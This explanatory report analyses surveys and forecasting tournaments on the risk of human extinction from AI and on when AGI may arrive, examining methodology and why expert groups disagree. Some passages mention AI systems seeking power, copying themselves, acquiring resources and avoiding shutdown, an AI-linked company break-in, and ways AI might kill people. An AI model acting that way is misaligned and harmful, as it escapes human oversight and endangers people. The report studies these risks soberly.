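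So about as many researchers consider the danger remote as put its probability at 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything" and that outsiders cannot defer to it as they normally would to an expert consensus. He is right that there is no consensus on a number, but more than a fringe of AI researchers take the possibility seriously, at least among those who reply to surveys.

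The 2023 answers were nearly as spread out. For the general question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Since the median was 5%, the top of that range must have been between 19% and 24%, so at most a quarter of respondents gave 25% or higher. Fewer respondents gave high answers to the broad question, with about one in ten putting at least 25% on an extremely bad outcome.

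Grace and colleagues write at one point in the 2023 paper that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. They mean 10% or more, which is how they label their chart. The median for the loss-of-control version was exactly 10%, so at most half of those respondents can have answered above 10%, and the 51.4% must include people who answered exactly 10%.

### Two common misreadings

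The 5% in the 2023 result is the median probability that respondents gave for extinction or severe disempowerment, though people sometimes misreport it as "5% of AI researchers expect extinction". A respondent who answered 5% thinks there is a 95% chance that neither outcome will happen. Scientific American correctly reported, in an article critical of the survey, that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. The share of researchers who think disaster is more likely than not can't be worked out from the median.

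The 5% figure is the median of researchers' separate answers about extinction or severe disempowerment, but it is also misread as a shared estimate of the chance that everyone dies. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers*, for example, reported that more than 1,500 researchers see "a 5 percent chance" that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. Like Gizmodo's report, this leaves out severe disempowerment. It also makes the median sound like a joint finding, although at least a quarter of the researchers gave a figure of almost 20% or higher. IFLScience called the 5% the "mean prediction", but the mean was more than 15%.

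In 2023, half of the AI researchers who answered the general question gave at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In December 2024, half gave at least a 10% chance.

### What the same researchers think about the rest of AI's future

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good long-run outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Grace and colleagues found that a researcher's seniority made little difference to the probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome.

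The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. Respondents in the later surveys seem to have shifted towards expecting more moderate outcomes.

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked roughly 650 respondents how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Large majorities thought it likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals (82%) and would often surprise people (69%). The only trait with a median below an even chance was "Take actions to attain power". Respondents mostly accepted that future AI will be unpredictable, but they were less convinced that it will seek power, the step on which the usual argument for extinction most depends. This may be one reason why the typical estimate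 is only 5% or 10%, although the survey did not ask people to explain their numbers.

AI Impacts also asked how much concern eleven worrying scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In 2024 the most common worry was AI making it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes, which 83% said deserved substantial or extreme concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion was second, at 77%. Between 69% and 72% were as concerned about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and growing inequality. The scenarios closest to the usual story of extinction ranked lower, with 46% for powerful AI systems with the wrong goals and 43% for such a system causing a catastrophe. The order was much the same in 2023.

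This ranking does not contradict the answers on extinction. A researcher can be certain that deepfakes will do harm and also think extinction unlikely but far worse, and respondents had no way to say which consideration decided their answer. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that "concern" could reflect how likely a scenario is, how bad it would be, or both. The ranking does show that most AI researchers do not worry mainly about extinction. Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer.

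In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research, compared with 59% in 2022. Since about half of the 2023 respondents also gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, some people probably hold both views. They may think the public is worried about the wrong risks, or they may find it easier to dismiss other people's fears than to give a probability of zero themselves.

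Support for safety research is much broader than concern about extinction. The share of respondents who wanted society to prioritise it more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Most of the increase came before ChatGPT's release. However, the survey defines safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than making it more capable. Its examples include making machine-learning systems easier to interpret and studying how policy could spread the benefits of AI, so a researcher could easily support it without fearing extinction.

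Respondents were more cautious about one safety problem, Russell's warning that a machine will do what people ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54% called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field, and 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI. But they generally did not think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems. This fits with the long timescales many of them expected, since someone who thinks a problem is serious but distant may reasonably prefer to leave it until the relevant machines are closer.

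Researchers are almost evenly divided over whether AI development should speed up, slow down or continue at its current pace. AI Impacts asked which global rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. In 2023, 38% chose faster progress, 27% the current speed and 35% slower progress. In December 2024 the figures were 34%, 29% and 34%. The share who wanted progress to be "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, but the total for slower progress hardly changed.

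The instruction about all projects meant that respondents had to set aside a common objection to slowing down, that less careful competitors would take the lead. Even so, only about a third preferred a slower pace. Someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster may also expect AI to cure diseases, or may doubt that extra time would make it safer. But the figures don't support the idea that AI researchers as a group want to go faster.

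Playtech reports that in a newer but much smaller poll, conducted by Cybernews in October 2026, nearly 40% of 103 researchers thought development of the most advanced systems should slow. AI Impacts found 34% in 2024, but it asked about AI progress in general. The Cybernews sample is also too small to distinguish 40% from 34%, because its margin of error is nine or ten points in either direction.

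## When do experts expect AI to match human abilities?

In December 2024, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098. Other forecasters have since given dates from 2027 to 2050, mostly for less demanding milestones.

### The dates in four surveys

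The figures up to 2023 are from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 are from Portfolio.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some accounts, including Portfolio's, give 2059 for the 2022 survey. That date comes from a preliminary post by Grace (2022), who put HLMI 37 years away. The later paper also gives 37 years, so the difference is probably due to rounding.

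Portfolio reports that the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to time passing, and the other 19 to an earlier forecast date. The forecast date barely moved from 2016 to the summer of 2022, then moved 13 years earlier by October 2023.

### How the answers become one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points to estimate that person's probability for every year. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. For example, if three people's curves are at 90%, 45% and 15% in 2047, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2047, even though none of the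 three curves is at 50% that year.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked how much these choices matter. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But most fits were acceptable, and using curves that matched every answer exactly hardly changed the combined result.

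The averaging matters more. In the 2023 data, the average probability of full automation of labour reaches 80% only in 2843. Most respondents' curves are close to certainty long before then, but a minority's stay low enough to hold the average down. Using the median probability for each year avoids this, though Adamczewski has very little confidence that it is the better method.

Researchers also disagree far more than a single date suggests. The narrow band around the average in the published charts shows how precisely the survey estimated that average, not how much respondents disagree. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Many respondents put the chance of full automation of labour by 2100 close to 0%, and many others put it close to 100%, with fewer in between.

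### Two questions, 56 years apart

In all four surveys, researchers expected full automation of labour to become possible more than 50 years after HLMI, the point at which machines can do every task better than people. But an occupation consists of tasks, so such machines should be able to do every occupation too, and full automation should be possible no later than HLMI.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the 56-year gap. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap must come from how AI Impacts asked them, and the paper points to two differences. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption seems unlikely to account for the gap unless many researchers expect a disaster that sets science back by decades.

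The other difference looks more important. Before estimating when all labour would be automated, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question, whereas "every task" doesn't bring any particular difficulty to mind. These specific examples may have made automation harder to imagine, although a more specific question about extinction made people give a higher probability.

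*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But both of the survey's definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The years that companies take to adopt new technology would therefore explain a long delay only if respondents ignored that instruction, as some may have.

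Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of one question and combines the answers with equal weight. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The two sets of answers are inconsistent, so the combined date may not match what anyone believes. Quoting only the earlier HLMI date is worse, though common. Of 20 articles Adamczewski checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported either date. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

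The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40. In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. The published date combines both groups' answers.

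This difference is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That change is still real, because AI Impacts used both forms of the question each time, and even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. One possible reason for the effect is that people asked to name the year when the chance reaches 90% have to accept that such a year will come, while people asked for probabilities can answer 0%. Many did, and the median answer for full automation of labour within ten years was 0%.

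### How other forecasters' dates compare

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members it surveys repeatedly to track changes in their views. It also asks superforecasters and the public many of the same questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the April and May 2026 round, the median expert expected AGI by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

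Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who agreed, and who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives before 2100, would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%. Without the assumption, their 50% date would be later than 2050.

Panel members were also predicting when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. The institute has misreported answers to this kind of question before. It initially said that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, a figure that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to events. A comment under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records the correction.

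The panel's date is later than the 2042 that AI Impacts found for HLMI. This is odd, because the panel answered 16 months later and its definition should be easier to meet, since it leaves out physical work. One possible reason is that the panel includes people other than AI researchers, who may be more sceptical. Another is that its definition refers to occupations, and the AI Impacts surveys suggest that this wording alone can make forecasts decades later.

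Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. Between 2023 and 2025, their median date moved from 2039 to 2031, according to Grace and colleagues. Metaculus settles the question with specific tests of what a system can do, and RAND notes that the forecast dates moved earlier even for versions of the question that include robotics.

The shortest forecast here comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human ones without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, had given a 50% chance of this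 happening before 2029.

| Forecasters | When asked | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
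| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | 2025 | AI passes a set of capability tests | 2031 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best humans without AI | Probably 2027 |

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast because of a report published on 5 November by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating. Lifland and colleagues, who published five days later, acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors.

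According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outsiders cannot check the most important evidence because Anthropic removed it from the report as commercially sensitive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The milestone also covers only one occupation, so the forecast could be right without contradicting a later date for all human work.

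Researchers also disagree about whether present methods can lead to AGI. In a 2025 survey by AAAI, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Playtech reports that in the October 2026 Cybernews poll, 52% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough and 26% thought they might be.

Some people who think AGI will need a breakthrough do not expect a long wait. In the same poll, 66% believed that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% must hold both views. The poll defined AGI as performing at the level of a well-trained person, which is an easier standard to meet than any of the AI Impacts or panel definitions.

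### How earlier forecasts turned out

No one can check a forecast for 2042 yet, but the 2016 survey also asked about milestones only a few years away. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* concludes that text generation and coding advanced faster than researchers expected, while game playing and robotics advanced more slowly. It also finds slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest.

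The median forecast in the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* was that AI would write high-school essays as well as people by 2026. AI clearly reached that milestone early, as chatbots were writing competent essays by 2023. The same researchers expected AI to match human truck drivers by 2027 and retail salespeople by 2031. Those dates have not passed, but researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for both occupations and for surgeons. AI researcher was the only occupation they expected AI to match sooner than the 2016 respondents had.

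Experts therefore do not always underestimate AI. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts has asked about since 2016, researchers later moved their forecasts further into the future for 15 and closer for only three. (Some of this may reflect disagreement over whether a task has already been done, since the organisers kept every task on the list.) Even between 2022 and 2023, when the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, forecasts for individual tasks moved by an average of only one year. The HLMI date seems to depend on more than what researchers expect in the next few years.

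The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made forecasts that can be tested sooner. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups expected AI to manage tasks of three to four hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April.

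### What the dates mean for estimates of risk

People who come to expect HLMI sooner can raise their estimate of extinction risk over a given period without thinking AI any more dangerous. Suppose someone thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of quickly causing a disaster once it exists. If they give it a 10% chance of arriving in the next decade, they should put the risk from it in that decade at 2%. If they raise the chance of arrival to 60%, the risk becomes 12%. Their estimate for all time would hardly change if they had always expected HLMI to arrive eventually.

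An estimate of the risk over the next decade, like Hubinger's, depends heavily on the expected date of HLMI. A limit of 100 years makes little difference when most respondents expect HLMI well before then. AI Impacts' general question on extinction has no time limit, which may be why the answers hardly changed when respondents' expected date for HLMI moved.

Less time to prepare could also raise the 20% itself, because governments would have fewer years to write rules and researchers fewer years to learn how to control the systems. RAND warns that if AGI is one to four years away, as some leaders of AI companies believe, much of the preparation it recommends may come too late. Extra years would help less, however, if safety research can make little progress until the dangerous systems exist.

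The danger also does not have to begin when AI matches people. In 2023, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development think the gap could be much shorter. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mother Jones, says that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

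## Why do different groups of experts give such different answers?

Superforecasters have put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 1%, while people who work to prevent global catastrophes typically put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 25%. Part of that gap exists because the second question is broader. But a large gap remains when both groups answer the same question, and the main reason seems to be that they start from different assumptions about how to judge something that has never happened. The best evidence comes from two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which people who disagreed argued with one another for weeks or months.

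### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview, that congressional hearings and workshops on AI take for granted that the risk is large enough to matter, yet people rarely state the probability they start from. The institute wanted to put such numbers on record. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. About 30 of them specialised in AI. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives totals of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions, so the two totals are probably the wrong way round.)

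Over the tournament's four stages, participants made their own forecasts, then discussed and revised them in teams. Each team wrote up its members' arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations. The institute could score forecasts for 2030 against events, but it would have to wait decades to do the same for 2050 and 2100. For those later dates it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and scored better the closer they came.

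Some evidence suggests that people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts are also good short-range forecasters, but nobody knows whether they are better at long-range questions. Scoring people this way may also reward them for knowing their peers. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

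The table gives the median forecasts.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For 2030 it was 200 times as high, although forecasts as small as one in a million are hard to take literally. Both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. The experts' medians imply roughly a one-in-four chance that a disaster that killed at least a tenth of humanity would kill nearly everyone, and the superforecasters' imply a chance of less than one in five. In the 2008 Oxford poll, by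 contrast, participants gave the same probability to AI killing a billion people as to AI killing everyone.

Much of the argument within the teams was about whether AI could kill everyone even if it tried. Sceptics said the logistics would be extremely difficult, people would defend themselves, and AI would have little reason to hunt down the millions in remote places. Others listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies not yet invented as possible means, and pointed out that AI might need to succeed only once. Participants also disagreed about whether people would give AI control of critical systems. Some thought it would look too risky, while others thought the gain in efficiency would be too tempting.

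The superforecasters considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, though only about half as likely to cause a catastrophe. They and the AI experts disagreed eightfold about the probability of extinction from AI, but both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats.

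The two sides did not agree on the probability itself. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed and no result would embarrass them for decades. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others would be. The first pattern is weak evidence of bias, though, because someone who honestly expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would also make extreme forecasts only for the distant future.

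### The follow-up between sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how it recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts, and asked them to work out together why they disagreed. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant.

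In a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, a sceptical group and a worried group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* defines this as extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but not necessarily because the sceptics had persuaded them. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

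The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. For example, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% might think there is a 20% chance that AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.4% if it does and fall to 0.4% if it does not. At least half the people in each group had a crux about as informative as this one.

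One of the best questions was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The answer would affect both groups, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, on average, it would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the disagreement about 2100 did not depend on anything the participants expected to learn by 2030.

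The sceptics said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 demonstrated harmful behaviour outside the laboratory, so it should have shifted some sceptics' views, although breaking into a company is a different ability from copying oneself and avoiding shutdown.

### How far apart other experts are

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. Its organisers polled attendees in February 2026. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Even in this group, individual estimates of the risk ranged from 5% to 95%.

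Nordic experts were just as divided. In November 2026, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and other experts how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a short summary in Swedish, some called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%.

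Experts' views also vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI could take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were in academia. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating it, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles and were more sceptical that explosive growth would follow. The interviews covered only this one source of risk, so they do not show how likely either group considered extinction.

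### Who joins each group

Like the early conference polls, the summit poll partly reflects who attended, so its 25% is a poor guide to what experts in general believe. The institute selected people even more strongly for its 2023 study, because it needed participants who disagreed. It recruited the worried experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through effective altruism, a movement in which many people see AI as a leading threat. The estimates of 0.12% and 20% come from the two ends of the debate, and most AI researchers who answer surveys are somewhere in between.

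Something similar may explain why researchers at companies and universities disagree. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and has seen decades of broken promises about AI. One PhD student said that raising an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher said that academics feared losing funding. Managers at the companies encouraged conversations about the subject. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

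These accounts are plausible and come from people who know both places, but they are not strong evidence. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, but only 25 took part, and ten of those came through other participants' recommendations or professional contacts.

Once people have joined a group, their colleagues may help keep their opinions stable. For both sides in the 2023 study, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than because they want to fit in. The three Chalmers professors may have influenced one another in either way, or reached their views separately.

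Differences in who joins each field can explain why one group's average estimate of the risk is higher than another's, but they don't show which estimate is closer to the truth. Someone may have gone into AI safety because they are drawn to dramatic ideas, or because they understood a real danger early.

### Whether the sceptics know the arguments

In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, asked whether there was reason to doubt the tournament's results. He suggested, among other things, that many participants had never met the arguments before, and that even a clever person could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

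The 2023 study was a good test of this. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on AI alone, more than twice as long as the worried participants, and could summarise the other side's arguments well. Their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points, so unfamiliarity cannot be the main explanation for superforecasters' scepticism. A reader who commented on the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the worried group's position left out that group's own first point, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission might matter, because that point makes survival the outcome that needs explaining.

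Unfamiliarity is a better explanation for the views of ordinary AI researchers. In Field's earlier survey, most respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in the argument for extinction risk, or only heard of it. Several of the academics interviewed in 2025 had given little thought to AI improving itself, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. However, nobody has tested whether spending 80 hours on the arguments would raise these researchers' estimates, and the superforecasters' experience suggests that it might not.

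### Different outcomes and different dates

Some of the differences between published figures come from the questions asked rather than from disagreement. The tournament counted only deaths, while the summit and Svenska Dagbladet also counted futures in which people survive but lose control. One summit attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Even within the tournament, the AI experts' median was 3% for extinction and 12% for a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' median was nearly six times as high for the catastrophe as for extinction.

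But experts also disagree within a single study, where everyone answers the same question. The sceptics and worried experts of 2023 agreed on a detailed definition, including the size of the world economy, yet their estimates still differed by more than a factor of 100. The Nordic respondents all received the same definition and deadline, but some called the risk low while others put it as high as 80%.

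The gap was much smaller in one part of the 2023 study, where the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, or average human well-being below four out of ten. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The worried participants placed most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the thousand years. Many sceptics doubted that AI was safe but thought disaster was unlikely to come soon or to kill everyone. The institute changed the period and the outcomes at once, so the result does not show which change mattered more.

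### How fast AI will advance

The sceptics and the worried group in 2023 hardly differed on when machines would match people, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental side of more than 95% of economically relevant work. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need great physical capabilities to do severe damage, and that people would still be needed for a "long tail" of tasks.

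Forecasts that assume AGI arrives point the same way. After the tournament, participants gave the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Different expectations about AGI therefore explain only a little of the gap, which shrank from about ninefold to sixfold. When the deadline moved to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, not much more than a factor of two apart. Again, allowing more time after AGI seems to bring the groups closer than agreeing that it will arrive. (The later questions did not repeat the tournament's detailed definition of extinction, so the comparison is approximate.)

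Superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks forecasts on 38 of the tournament's questions whose answers are now known. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

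The experts' success on some questions does not show that they are also right about extinction. Experts and superforecasters both overestimated progress in cutting the cost of green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off. Overall the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants with better short-range records were no more or less worried about the long run. By spring 2026 the typical superforecaster on the institute's current panel expected AGI slightly earlier than the typical expert did, so different expectations about its date are unlikely to explain why those groups disagree now.

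Disagreement about how fast AI will advance may matter more to the split between companies and universities. Fifteen of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Those who think AI will soon do both have reason to expect rapid acceleration, because human time would no longer slow the process, while those who think AI will get stuck on ideas expect people to remain the bottleneck. Company researchers said that, from inside the companies, they had seen earlier objections of this sort turn out to be wrong. Outsiders cannot easily check such impressions, and insiders would presumably have them even if they were overestimating their own progress.

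### What to assume about an event without precedent

The remaining explanation, which is the hardest to test and probably the most important, is that the two groups started from different views of history. The sceptics of 2023 tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of a species of eight billion very unlikely. The worried group pointed out that many less intelligent species, such as large mammals, died out as humans spread across the continents, and thought that AI far more capable than people could drive us extinct in the same way. Both comparisons are reasonable, and no amount of evidence about current AI can show which is right.

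The groups also differed over how far to trust an argument with many steps. Hadshar cites one such argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that it will become possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI that can plan and act strategically, an 80% chance that people will have strong incentives to build it, a 40% chance that making it safe will be much harder than making it attractive to use, and a 65% chance that some systems will then seek power in ways that do enormous damage. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he multiplied them and got about 14%. Further steps lowered his estimate for an existential catastrophe to 5%.

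Someone who accepted the structure but halved each of those four probabilities, without considering any single step absurd, would get one-sixteenth of the final answer. That is about 0.3%, close to the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100. A worried reader might object that the calculation should instead list everything that has to go right for humanity to survive and multiply those probabilities. The starting assumption about which outcome needs a long explanation can therefore determine the result before anyone looks at the evidence.

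Readers of the institute's summary argued over who has the burden of proof. One suggested that the worried side relies on long arguments because it is predicting a break with history, whereas a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has happened before. Another agreed but thought this was a problem for the worried side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their good judgement. That is a fair reason to be cautious about high estimates, but a weaker reason to be confident in very low ones, since the superforecasters earned their reputations mainly on short-range political and economic questions, where assuming that little will change is often right.

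Some of the disagreement may come from expressing ignorance as a single percentage. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses the example of a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. Only one side is known to have a star, but as many as four might. Two people who know the same facts could therefore put the chance of rolling a star at 17% or 67%, depending on whether they report the chance that the evidence supports or the highest chance it allows. CSET recommends reporting both. Some of the experts Svenska Dagbladet polled went further and said that too little is known to make any estimate.

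## How much weight can these survey numbers bear?

The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility of extinction or severe disempowerment seriously, but poor evidence of how likely either outcome is. Critics object that too few people reply, that AI Impacts asks leading questions about a topic its funders chose, and that nobody can estimate such a probability. Some of these objections are much stronger than others.

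### Who replies

The share of invited researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in the 2024 survey. If people who answer hold different opinions from people who don't, the results will be inaccurate however large the sample is, an error statisticians call non-response bias.

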